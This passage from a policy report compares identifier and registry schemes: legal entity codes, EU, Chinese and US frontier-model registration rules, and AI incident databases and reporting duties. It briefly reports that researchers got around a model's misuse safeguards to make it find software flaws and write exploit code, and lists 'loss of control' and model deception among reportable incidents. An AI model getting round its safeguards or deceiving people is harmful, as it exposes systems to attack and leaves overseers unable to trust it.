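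India shows the effect of regulation most clearly. Its number of codes grew by 49.2% in 2025, according to GLEIF's chief executive (Kech, 2026), and it now has about 369,000, more than the United States. GLEIF's *Global LEI System Business Report* (2026) attributes continued growth in India, Latvia and Lithuania mainly to regulatory requirements.

Regulators have been less strict about renewal. A code lapses if its holder does not renew it each year, and 1,187,480 codes, 35% of the total, had lapsed by the end of July. Perrott explains in *LEI Status Requirements* that several reporting laws require the firm filing a report to have a current code for new transactions, but allow some of the other codes in the report to have lapsed. A fund that needed a code to open an account in 2018 may therefore have had no reason to pay to renew it.

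LEI Worldwide, a company that sells codes, calculated that 60% of American codes and 55% of British ones had lapsed by April 2026, compared with 15% in India. Its more convincing explanation is that the Reserve Bank of India ties the code to continuing obligations at banks, so a lapse has consequences. It also suggested that providers in the United States and Britain compete to issue codes and neglect renewals, but this is doubtful for the United States, which GLEIF ranks as the second least competitive market in the world.

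China has about 101,000 codes, and GLEIF put its non-renewal rate at 97.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the highest in the world. At the start of 2022 China was not among the five countries with the highest rates, and the fifth-highest rate was 58%. GLEIF gives no reason for the collapse in renewals, although it opened an office in China in 2025 and agreed with Qichacha, a Chinese business-information company, to match its codes to Qichacha's records. China still has its issuer and its seat on the executive committee, but hardly any Chinese holders now confirm that their records are correct.

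### Russia after the 2022 invasion

Russia's issuer is the National Settlement Depository, which keeps the central records of Russian securities and belongs to the Moscow Exchange group. The Central Bank of Russia sponsored its entry into the system, according to A-Team Insight. As late as April 2017, the central bank hosted the regulators' executive committee in Moscow (Bank of Russia, 2017).

The European Union sanctioned the depository on 3 June 2022, and the depository challenged the sanctions in court, according to Moscow Exchange's *NSD appeals to the Council of the European Union*. The United States sanctioned it on 12 June 2024, according to BlackSeaNews' *National Settlement Depository (NSD; JSC NATIONAL SETTLEMENT DEPOSITORY)*. GLEIF nevertheless kept it as an issuer. The figures below come from the 2022, 2025 and 2026 editions of GLEIF's *National Settlement Depository, Russia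 Data Quality Report*.

| | December 2021 | March 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codes on record | 1,308 | 1,518 | 1,599 |
| Lapsed codes | 653 (50%) | 850 (56%) | 863 (54%) |
| New codes that month | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Renewals that month | 47 | 47 | 34 |
| Days with a valid data upload | 31 of 31 | 31 of 31 | 31 of 31 |

The depository has issued few new codes, but it was already issuing few before the war. It still sends its files to GLEIF every day. Western institutions still use the codes. The *Market Link Guide* from Clearstream, a Luxembourg depository that has restricted its Russian services, identifies the National Settlement Depository by its LEI.

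Despite the political break, the committee still lists Russia as a member and Belarus as an observer, with a note that each country's authority "has agreed not to participate" in meetings at present. The other regulators kept the two countries out of meetings without removing them from the system.

Russian holders also renew less often. The non-renewal rate for Russia rose from 58% in early 2022, according to GLEIF's *Quarterly Business Report* (2022), to 71.4% in the second quarter of 2026. Perhaps half of that rise is unrelated to the war, because the average non-renewal rate outside the EU also rose by about six percentage points over the same period. The rest may well come from Russian companies that lost access to Western markets and no longer need a current code.

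GLEIF could have ended the depository's accreditation and moved its codes to other issuers, as it did with DTCC's. The codes would have survived, but their records would probably have gone out of date faster, since Western issuers were leaving Russia. The London Stock Exchange's parent group suspended all products and services for customers in Russia in March 2022, according to Rappler's *London Stock Exchange Group suspends all services*.

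People who enforce sanctions also have reason to want Russian companies to keep their codes. In a GLEIF (2023) case study, the German data company WM Datenservice asked authorities to put an LEI beside every organisation on a sanctions list, because searching by name is slow and uncertain. WM Datenservice issues LEIs and would gain from such a rule, but its point is sound, because a bank can freeze the right account more reliably if the company has the same code in Moscow and Frankfurt.

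Russia is an easy test of the LEI because the depository's codes are about 0.05% of the world total and Russia did not try to replace them with a rival code. A break with China would put about sixty times as many codes in doubt.

### Gaps in the records

Coverage depends on which organisations need a code to trade or report. About 101,000 Chinese organisations have one, roughly one for every 5,000 of the more than 500 million organisations in Qichacha's database. A small manufacturer that borrows from a local bank and never buys a derivative may not need a code, even if it supplies half an industry.

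A lapsed code still refers to the same organisation, but its registry entry may be out of date. Nobody has confirmed the details for at least a year, and the company may have changed its address or merged with a rival.

Ownership information is weaker still. Since 2017 GLEIF has collected data on each holder's parents, and 99% of holders have reported something. But 89% reported having no direct parent. The system counts only a parent that includes the holder in its consolidated accounts, so an individual who owns a company outright does not qualify. Another 4% named a parent with a code, 4% had a parent without one, and 3% kept the information private.

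As of June 2026, issuers had fully confirmed only 51.2% of the direct-parent links in which both companies had codes. In *gleif_ownership*, Peixoto (2026) assembled the 1 October data into a network with 170,510 links between companies and their parents. Only 20,579 links (12%) included a percentage of ownership. A few of the percentages exceeded 100, and four organisations appeared as their own parents. Although the code reliably identifies the company that signed a contract, it is a poor way to find out who controls that company.

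### Law in place of a network effect

A company without an LEI can still sell its products and, in many countries, borrow money. Like the developer of the unregistered model Wren, it loses little by not registering unless someone requires the code for something it wants. MiFID II made the code a condition of access to European trading. A rule that data centres may host only registered frontier models would work the same way, and would also reach foreign developers who wanted to use those data centres.

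Regulators had their own reason to choose one code. A supervisor who wants to know how much a Japanese insurer owes European banks needs codes for both the insurer and the banks, so they gain when Japan adopts the same system. This network effect among a few dozen authorities was strongest just after a crisis that had hurt most of them. They also agreed on the format and the supervising committee before many countries had their own codes to defend.

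The rules requiring LEIs became hard to undo once they were in force. Backers of a rival code would have to persuade one regulator after another to amend its rules, and if one country dropped its requirement, its companies would still need an LEI to trade in Europe. This makes the system less exposed than the CVE list to a decision by one government. It could still be weakened if a large bloc wrote a different code into its laws, as some Europeans have discussed doing for software flaws.

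Mandates also maintain only the parts of a system that they cover. A domain owner who stops paying eventually loses the name and its visitors, so owners of busy sites renew without being required to. The holder of a lapsed LEI often notices no difference. Unlike an expired domain name, though, an LEI is never reassigned to someone else, so old documents that contain the code keep their meaning. For models, a rule that requires a number at release would probably produce a durable identifier and an outdated record. To keep the record current, regulators would have to impose a continuing duty, as the Reserve Bank of India has done with its banks.

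## National registries of frontier models in the EU, China and the United States

The first proposals for frontier model registries were for national ones, and governments have followed that part of the advice. But the EU, China and the United States record different models and collect different facts about them, and only China assigns them numbers.

### Two early designs

OpenAI released GPT-4, then the strongest model behind ChatGPT, in March 2023. Four months later, in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) complained that governments knew only what companies chose to disclose about such models. They proposed that each country set a threshold slightly above GPT-4 and require developers to register any model beyond it. Developers would confidentially report the model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities,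 but would not hand over the model itself.

The most powerful rule that Hadfield and colleagues proposed would have made it illegal to deploy or use an unregistered model, so a bank buying an AI service would ask for proof of registration first. European trading law spread the Legal Entity Identifier in the same way. Hadfield and colleagues left safety standards for later because they thought officials had to learn who was building what before they could write sensible rules. Two of the three have ties to the industry. Hadfield had advised OpenAI since 2018, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced in 2026 that it was hiring Cuéllar. The proposal did little to favour OpenAI, though, since GPT-4's successor would have been among the first models to need registration.

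Hadfield then helped to turn the idea into a detailed design. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, listed the facts a developer should submit before releasing a model:

- who the developer is, and whether outsiders can download the model
- the number of parameters (the adjustable values that training sets), the computation used and the hardware
- the amount, type and origin of the training data, with a general description of the model's architecture
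- security measures, test results, the model's functions and how the developer monitors it after release

Developers would have to confirm or correct each entry twice a year. A similar continuing duty keeps Indian companies' LEI records current. Governments would run the registries themselves, keep most of the contents confidential and fine offenders a percentage of their annual turnover. Like the 2023 proposal, the design would not require developers to obtain a licence or meet a safety standard.

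McKernon and colleagues propose reducing the work of registration by letting developers group models into families and keep full details only for the most capable members. This is sensible for a regulator who wants to know what the strongest models can do, but less useful after an accident, because the model involved may be a smaller member of the family that the registry describes only in outline.

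They also wanted national registries to be interoperable and to follow international standards. But there was no agreed standard for naming models, and the fields in their summary do not include an identifier. This is surprising because one of their precedents is an American database that tracks medical devices by a unique identifier. Two registries built to this design could both describe the same model well and still have no quick way to match their entries.

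### Europe's list of models and its database of systems

The EU has one record for the most capable general-purpose models and another for AI systems with sensitive uses, such as hiring. Secondary accounts often confuse the two records.

The EU's AI Act uses a FLOP threshold, a number of arithmetic operations used in training above which a legal duty applies. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations (ten trillion trillion) poses "systemic risk", meaning that its failures could do serious harm across the EU. According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, an online edition of the law as amended to July 2026, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. The notice must include the information showing that the model meets the condition.

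Developers may argue that a model above the threshold is not dangerous, and the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model that nobody has notified, or one below the threshold. It notes on its AI Act help site that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive. The threshold is therefore a starting point, but it still settles most cases, because developers can calculate whether a model exceeds it without waiting for anyone's judgment.

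Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, leaving out trade secrets. This is the nearest thing in European law to a public registry of frontier models. The article does not set a deadline for the first list, specify its fields or provide for numbering the models. In September 2026 the Commission declined to tell journalists which model versions were available in the EU, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

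The lack of an official list makes it harder for outsiders to check which developers have complied with the law. Every developer of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of its training data, with a later deadline for older models. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that the researchers found 39 summaries and thought 20 more should exist. The second figure is an estimate because they had to work out for themselves which models the law covered. A public list with one entry per model would let them count the missing summaries.

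Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by demanding information, testing models, ordering a developer to reduce risks, and restricting or recalling a model, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers before the Office, explains in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions. In September, after incidents involving OpenAI's AI agents, a Commission spokesman said it could recall models "in extreme cases and where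 necessary".

According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, developers must register a system in the EU database of high-risk systems before putting it on the market if it has one of the sensitive uses listed in an annex to the AI Act. Safety components of power grids, water supplies and similar infrastructure go into national databases instead. If a firm builds a program that ranks job applicants and runs on a frontier model, the firm registers the program, but the model's developer doesn't have to register anything. The entry includes the program's trade name and any other reference that identifies it, but it has no separate field for the underlying model. A regulator who found that the model was biased could therefore not use the database to find every affected program.

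The two records are easy to confuse because a 2023 draft of the EU AI Act would have put models like the one behind ChatGPT into a public database. Hadfield and colleagues criticised that draft for exposing commercial details. The final law replaced this requirement with the notice and the list of models.

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act with a package called the Digital Omnibus. It postpones the main obligations for high-risk systems, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The duty to register those systems still formally applied from 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including business registration requirement for Annex III high-risk AI systems*. The Commission had proposed exempting companies from registration if they judge their own product harmless even though its use is on the sensitive list. The final text keeps the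 duty but requires less information, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The reform kept the two-week notice and the public list of models.

### China's filings and filing numbers

China's rules depend on who will use a service and have no FLOP threshold. Since March 2022, companies have had to file details of any recommendation algorithm "with public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities", a phrase that covers most services where many people read or post. Rules for synthetic media and generative AI, both from 2023, use the same test. A company that runs a model only for its own staff or for research does not have to file it, however large it is.

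Under the 2022 rules, a company has ten working days from launch to submit its name, the type of service, the type of algorithm and an assessment of its own risks. The regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), issues a number, which the company must display on its website or app with a link to the public entry. If the details change, the company has ten working days to update them. Each number refers to an algorithm, so one app may need several.

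Generative AI services go through a longer procedure. The developer applies to the CAC's provincial office, which examines the application before the national office does. A 2024 technical document requires the developer to have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, from subversion of the state to discrimination and breach of trade secrets. In a sample, at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The document also requires a company that builds on someone else's foundation model to use one that has been through the filing process. This is close to Hadfield and colleagues' rule for customers, although China's aims include political censorship, which was not part of their proposal.

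A service that passes receives its own number. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, filed a model called YunQue ("Skylark") under the number Beijing-YunQue-20230821, which gives the place, the name and a date. ByteDance later renamed the model Doubao, and the Doubao chatbot kept displaying the YunQue number. A good identifier should survive a change of name in this way. But the number identifies the service that the CAC admitted, and ByteDance has upgraded the model many times since August 2023, so a researcher can't tell from the number alone which version produced a given answer.

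The CAC publishes lists of approved services with their developers and approval numbers. It had approved 302 services by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year, and more than 700 by the end of 2025. Apps that connect to an approved model follow a lighter local procedure, which 105 had completed by the end of 2024. These apps must show users the name and approval number of the model they rely on, so someone who gets dangerous advice from a small Chinese travel app can look up whose model produced it. By contrast, people can't use the EU's database of high-risk systems to trace a program that ranks job applicants to its model.

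The official term for China's procedure means putting something on record, but the James Madison Institute, an American free-market think tank, argues that it has become a licensing regime that gives the government a veto over the AI products its citizens can use. The institute was warning the US government against similar powers, so it had reason to portray the Chinese system harshly. Its description is fair for public chatbots, however. Baidu, for example, could not open its chatbot Ernie to everyone until 31 August 2023, after the authorities had approved it. The description is less accurate for models that companies use internally or sell abroad, which need no approval under these rules.

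American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their chatbots in mainland China, so they do not file them there. The Chinese lists are therefore in effect a register of Chinese models. Companies such as Alibaba, which files at home and also supplies customers in Europe, are likely to be the first whose models appear in both Chinese and European records. These companies would know which entries match and could easily tell both regulators.

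### American rules without a public register

The United States had the beginnings of a federal record for about a year. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

California then passed its own law, SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026 and also covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes any computation the developer later uses to improve the model. When a developer releases such a model or substantially modifies one, it must publish a report on its own website with the release date, intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. They must also send the state's emergency office summaries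 of the risks from models they use internally, and report serious incidents to it.

The law does not require California to list or number models. The public receives more detail than Article 52 guarantees Europeans, but has to collect it from each company's website. Developers name their own models, and they have a motive to call a substantial change a minor update because a minor update needs no new report.

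New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to apply from January 2027. Negotiations brought it close to California's law. It has the same threshold and a similar duty to publish safety plans, but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee the large developers and issue yearly reports. The office could end up keeping a registry, since its staff will need to know which models exist, but the Act mainly regulates how developers manage risk.

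US Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, printed in full in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), invites developers to give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using classified tests of how well a model can attack or defend computer systems. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts this with the EU, where the criteria are public. A threshold based on ability can cover models that a FLOP threshold would miss, since a small, efficient model may be very good at hacking. But because the tests are classified, outsiders cannot tell which models are covered or why.

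The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if a major developer stays out, and that storing sensitive details about many models in federal systems would attract attackers. A confidential registry of the kind McKernon and colleagues proposed would carry the same security risk.

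Officials finished the voluntary framework for testing AI models in August, but the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it, Constantin reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). The framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Later that month, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House commitment on independent audits and internal controls, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

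Bills in Congress would write some of this into law. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers of systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme, and would bar them from releasing a system until they complied. The Congressional Research Service also mentions H.R. 6356, which would require tests of certain AI models before use, and a draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on transparency and security testing. Congress had passed none of these by early December 2026. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would come closest to creating a federal registry, because officials would need a file on every covered system.

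### One model under every rule

Suppose a company trains a model called Kestrel with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, about two and a half times the amount that the research group Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4. It plans to sell Kestrel in the EU, China and the United States, both as a chatbot and as a service for other firms.

Kestrel's training uses five times the EU threshold of 10²⁵ operations. The company knew the size of the run in advance, and Commission guidelines from 2025 expect developers to estimate it before the main run begins. The two weeks for notifying the Commission therefore start around then, rather than on day 18, when a steady 90-day run would cross the threshold. The Commission may hold a notice about Kestrel months before the company has a finished model or has even chosen its name. An identifier issued at that point would be more useful than the name, which may still change.

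If the company opens the chatbot to the public in China, it must pass the tests and display a filing number, regardless of how much computation was used to train the model. Firms there could not build public services on Kestrel until it had that number. If the company stays out of China, as American developers do, Kestrel has no entry there.

Kestrel was trained with half the computation at which the California and New York laws take effect, so the company does not have to report on it in either state. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would not cover it either. Suppose that a year later the company uses another 6 × 10²⁵ operations to improve the model's reasoning. The total would then be 1.1 × 10²⁶, which would make Kestrel a frontier model under California law, and its next release would need a report. The EU's guidelines treat later training by the same developer as part of the life of one model,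 so the European entry would continue. The same product would therefore look like a new model to an American researcher but an existing one to a European official.

Nobody outside the government and the company can tell whether Kestrel falls under the federal framework, because it might score highly on the classified tests despite its modest size.

| Rule | What triggers entry | What the developer provides | Who receives it | Identifier issued |
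|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, models with systemic risk | More than 10²⁵ operations, or designation | Evidence that the model meets the condition | The Commission, which must publish a list | None provided for |
| EU, high-risk database | A sensitive use, such as hiring | Details of the system and its purpose | The Commission and, for most entries, the public | None for the underlying model |
| China, algorithm filing | A service that could sway public opinion | Type of algorithm, type of service, self-assessment | The CAC, which publishes a short entry | Yes, for each algorithm |
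| China, generative AI filing | A generative service of that kind | Safety assessment and test results | The CAC, which publishes name, developer and number | Yes, for each approved service |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Release date, uses and restrictions, with risk summaries from large developers | The public, on the developer's website | No |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | More than 10²⁶ operations | Safety plans and related reports | The public and a state office | No |
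| US Executive Order 14409 | Result of a classified test | Access to the model, if the developer agrees | Federal agencies | None made public |

Only China issues numbers, so the real systems cannot yet conflict as the imaginary Aster and Birch did. Their problem is that a model can be missing from some of them. Kestrel, for example, has a European entry, no Californian one and perhaps a Chinese one. None of these rules appears to require a developer to state how another country's authorities refer to the same model.

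Aligning the thresholds would fill some of the gaps. If California adopted the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, its reports and the EU's list would cover roughly the same models. This would do little to match them with records in China, where the regulator looks at a model's audience, or in Washington, where tests measure hacking ability. But jurisdictions could share an identifier without sharing a threshold. The company could request one number for Kestrel and quote it wherever a law applies, as Huawei can with a CVE number.

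### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The Trump administration forced two frontier models off the market ten days after Trump signed the order that disclaimed any licensing requirement. Anthropic had released the two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was for general customers, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners who defend computer networks.

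On 12 June, an export-control directive required Anthropic to cut off access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Because the company could not check its users' nationality in real time, it switched both models off for everyone, including American customers, as its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. In a note titled *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig warned other developers to consider whether they needed ways to identify their users.

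The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around Fable 5's safeguards and make it find software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit the flaw. Anthropic repeated the work and found that several older models could do the same, including some of its own and one from the Chinese company Moonshot. Most of the public detail comes from Anthropic, which had a lot of money at stake, and the government has not published its evidence. It is therefore hard to judge whether the danger justified the order.

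On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex to a letter, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to customers worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after it became unavailable. In exchange, the German broadcaster DW reported, Anthropic accepted conditions on detecting and handling security problems. Anthropic also promised designated agencies earlier access to its strongest models and their safeguards before release. In the same weeks, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers at the government's request, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

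The legal basis was uncertain. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, the export regulations were a strained fit for the case, and the government had given up a more natural tool in May 2025 when it rescinded a rule that would have created an export category for AI model weights. Because there was no such category to cite, the letter of 26 June referred to Mythos 5 by its product name.

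The episode also bears on whether the federal framework is really voluntary. An essay in Just Security argues that the President could not lawfully have used the June order to impose a licence, because the order relies on no statute that would allow one. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* maintains that the framework is voluntary in name only. The two positions are compatible, because a developer may be legally free to refuse early access but has known since June that the Commerce Department can shut down a product in an afternoon. The Center is a frequent critic of the administration, but Anthropic's new promises and OpenAI's restricted release are what one would expect if it were right.

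The US government could control the model's release without a registry because it knew which company to write to, and that company ran the model on servers it could switch off or controlled by contract. An American official could cut off customers in Paris and Nairobi without consulting any authority there, and no foreign registry could have kept the model available. Unlike ICANN, which could refuse Ukraine's request to delete .ru, Anthropic had to obey its own government.

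After the order, people in every country still used the names Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for the same two products. But the order showed that registering only the underlying model would not be enough. From 26 June to 30 June, selected organisations could use Mythos 5 while Fable 5, built on the same model, stayed switched off, so a single status for the model would have been wrong for one of the products. The safeguards made the legal difference, so a useful record would need one number for the model and another for each product built on it.

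A developer that publishes its model's weights cannot shut down every copy. Moonshot has released the weights of earlier models in its Kimi series, and anyone with enough hardware can run a copy under any name. A government that wanted to withdraw such a model would have to write to every company hosting it, and each company would have to work out whether the file on its servers was the model named in the order.

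## AI incident databases and reporting duties

Harm caused by an AI model may be recorded in public databases or in reports to governments. The databases collect incidents mostly from news stories, so they hold only what journalists, courts or the companies involved have made public. Several governments require developers to report serious incidents to officials, who may learn much more but rarely have to publish it. Neither kind of record has a shared identifier for models, though one would be useful in both.

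### How a news story becomes an incident

The AI Incident Database started in 2018 as a spreadsheet, according to *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, a talk at the US standards agency NIST by McGregor (2026), who heads the nonprofit behind the database. Its founders drew partly on the CVE list of software vulnerabilities, according to Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*. Anyone can submit a news article, court filing or other source, and human editors decide whether it describes an incident.

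The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system played a part. Editors check that a source describes a specific event, that an AI system helped to cause it, that somebody suffered or narrowly escaped harm, and that the evidence is good enough. To judge the cause, they ask whether much the same harm would probably have happened without the system. They normally exclude errors that stay inside a company's testing, and they exclude most cases in which a built-in safeguard worked as designed.

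The editors give each event one number, however many sources report it. In one of the guide's examples, a local newspaper reports that a robotaxi blocked an ambulance, and a regulator later investigates. The newspaper story and the regulator's notice go under the same incident number, as would a lawsuit. If the same robotaxi system blocked another ambulance for similar reasons, editors would normally treat that as a separate event and link it to the first as a "variant". When they find that two numbers refer to one event, they retire one and redirect it to the other. The imaginary registries Aster and Birch needed a mapping table to do the same for Osprey.

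The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that leaves most of this work to software. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the steps:

1. A news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day groups those about the same happening and passes on the groups that concern AI.
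2. Language models sort each group into incidents, which caused harm, hazards, which plausibly could have, and unrelated news.
3. The models then classify every article separately, and the group takes the label that most of its articles received. If two of three articles describe a hazard, the whole event becomes a hazard.
4. Another model writes a title, a summary and other details from three of the articles.
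5. Software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and a model decides whether any of them describes the same event.

The OECD's monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later coverage is likely to become a separate entry. The OECD does not check the accuracy of the news it collects.

By spring 2026 the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents, while the OECD monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, according to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026). Both collections over-represent dramatic events that the English-language press covers. The monitor draws on news from around the world, whereas the AI Incident Database depends on what its contributors read. 123 named people had sent in 84% of its submissions, and only some of them used translation tools to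 look for foreign cases. A credit-scoring system that penalises poor districts in a country with few journalists would probably appear in neither collection.

### What happens when researchers compare them

The OECD monitor's tenfold larger size might suggest that it captures far more harm. Mengesha and colleagues tested this by asking only how often chatbots had encouraged suicide or self-harm among American users, or failed to discourage it, in 2024 and 2025.

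| | AI Incident Database, 2024 | AI Incident Database, 2025 | OECD monitor, 2024 | OECD monitor, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries | 2 | 12 | 8 | 77 |
| Cases about individuals | 2 | 6 | 1 | 3 |

The OECD's 85 entries came down to four cases after the researchers removed duplicates and articles about chatbots in general. The smaller database had eight cases among its 14 entries, though its category was slightly broader because it included suicidal thoughts. The researchers did not match individual cases across the two databases, so the exact overlap is unknown. Still, comparing countries or years by number of entries would mostly measure how often newspapers covered the same few deaths.

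Even a clean list of events is a poor measure of harm. The 12 entries from 2025 in the AI Incident Database represent between 10,014 and 110,025 instances, by a language model's estimate, because a few entries describe broad patterns. The researchers estimated from OpenAI's published usage figures that there were about 4 million such conversations that year.

The researchers also checked whether a language model and human readers agreed on which entries matched two such questions. The model's answers fell within the range of disagreement among the human readers, but the researchers warned that the check was too small to have much statistical weight.

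AIAAIC, another public database, accepts "controversies" about AI as well as incidents. In May 2024 it had 905 entries, compared with 657 in the AI Incident Database. According to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025), the two databases also store different fields, so merging them would require more than removing duplicates.

### The OECD's common form

The OECD tried to make reporting fields compatible before governments had settled on their own forms. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) narrows 88 possible questions to 29, drawing on four existing systems that include the AI Incident Database and the OECD's portal for product recalls. Ten of the 29 appear in at least three of the four systems, and the other 19 fill gaps.

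Only seven questions are compulsory:

- a title
- a description of the incident
- how the AI system was involved, for example as the direct cause or through human error
- who is submitting the report
- supporting material
- the severity, from "hazard" to "disaster"
- the type of harm

On this form, the date, the country, the developer, and the name and version of the AI system are all optional. If the hospital in Lisbon and the bank in Seoul both used it to report that the same model leaked private records, both reports could be complete without naming the model. Even if both filled in the name, the hospital might give its chatbot's brand name and the bank the underlying model's name. Both answers would be correct, but a computer would not match them.

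It makes sense for the question to be optional because anyone can fill in the form, and a patient who received bad advice may have no idea which model produced it. Perset and colleagues allow regulators to make more questions compulsory for their own purposes. A form for developers could easily require the exact version, since the developer is the one party that always knows it.

Adoption of the framework has been limited so far. Officials from the European Commission and two American government bodies co-chaired the expert group behind it, but the OECD's *Common reporting framework of AI Incidents* lists it as non-binding. The OECD is still developing a way for the public to submit reports in this format. The European Commission has sought to align its own reporting rules with the framework, which falls short of adopting it. China belongs neither to the OECD nor to the Global Partnership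 on AI, the intergovernmental group that approved the text. At the NIST workshop in May 2026, McGregor listed common data fields and "naming things" among the remaining tasks.

### What the law requires

The legal duties differ in what counts as an incident, who must report it and how quickly.

| Rule | What counts | Deadline | Recipient | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems (Article 73) | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law | 15 days, or 10 after a death and 2 for critical infrastructure or widespread breaches | National authorities | No duty to publish |
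| EU, models with systemic risk (Article 55) | The same definition | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days for signatories of the EU's code of practice | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No duty to publish |
| California, SB 53 | Stolen weights or loss of control that cause death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, some deception by a model | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | The state's emergency office | Anonymised yearly summaries from 2027 |
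| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Catastrophic harm, security breaches, loss of control | 72 hours | The state | No duty to publish reports |
| China, cybersecurity incident rules | Network incidents above a set size, with or without AI | 4 hours for most operators, 1 hour for critical infrastructure | The internet regulator's provincial office, or sector regulators and the police | No duty to publish |

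According to the European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on Article 73, the EU's reporting rules seek to follow the OECD wherever possible, and the two definitions list similar kinds of harm. The main difference is the word "serious", since the OECD counts damage to property but the EU counts only serious damage. Most events that a European company has to report would therefore count as OECD incidents, while many OECD incidents would never reach a European regulator. This overlap makes the two sets of data easier to combine.

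Article 73 may not produce many reports soon. The Commission expected it to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus has postponed the main obligations for high-risk systems. For example, the requirement to assess effects on fundamental rights now starts on 2 December 2027 (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Article 55 duty on the most capable models is already enforceable, and the Commission has a separate template for it. Filing a report does not count as an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

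California and New York require much less. Mengesha and colleagues note that both states' laws apply to only a handful of developers, and that as of May 2026 no jurisdiction outside the EU and these two states required AI-specific incident reports.

China is a partial exception. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require providers who discover illegal content to stop it, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report to the authorities. This duty is mostly about what a chatbot writes, so it would miss an AI agent that broke into a company's servers. The Chinese cybersecurity rules, in force since November 2025, would cover the break-in if it was large enough, for instance if it leaked the personal data of a million people. But the duty to report falls on the operator of the affected network, who may not know that an AI agent was responsible. Europe and the United States have similar cybersecurity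 rules. A regulator who wanted all the reports about one AI-driven attack might have to get the developer's from one office and the victim's from another.

### One escape, several records

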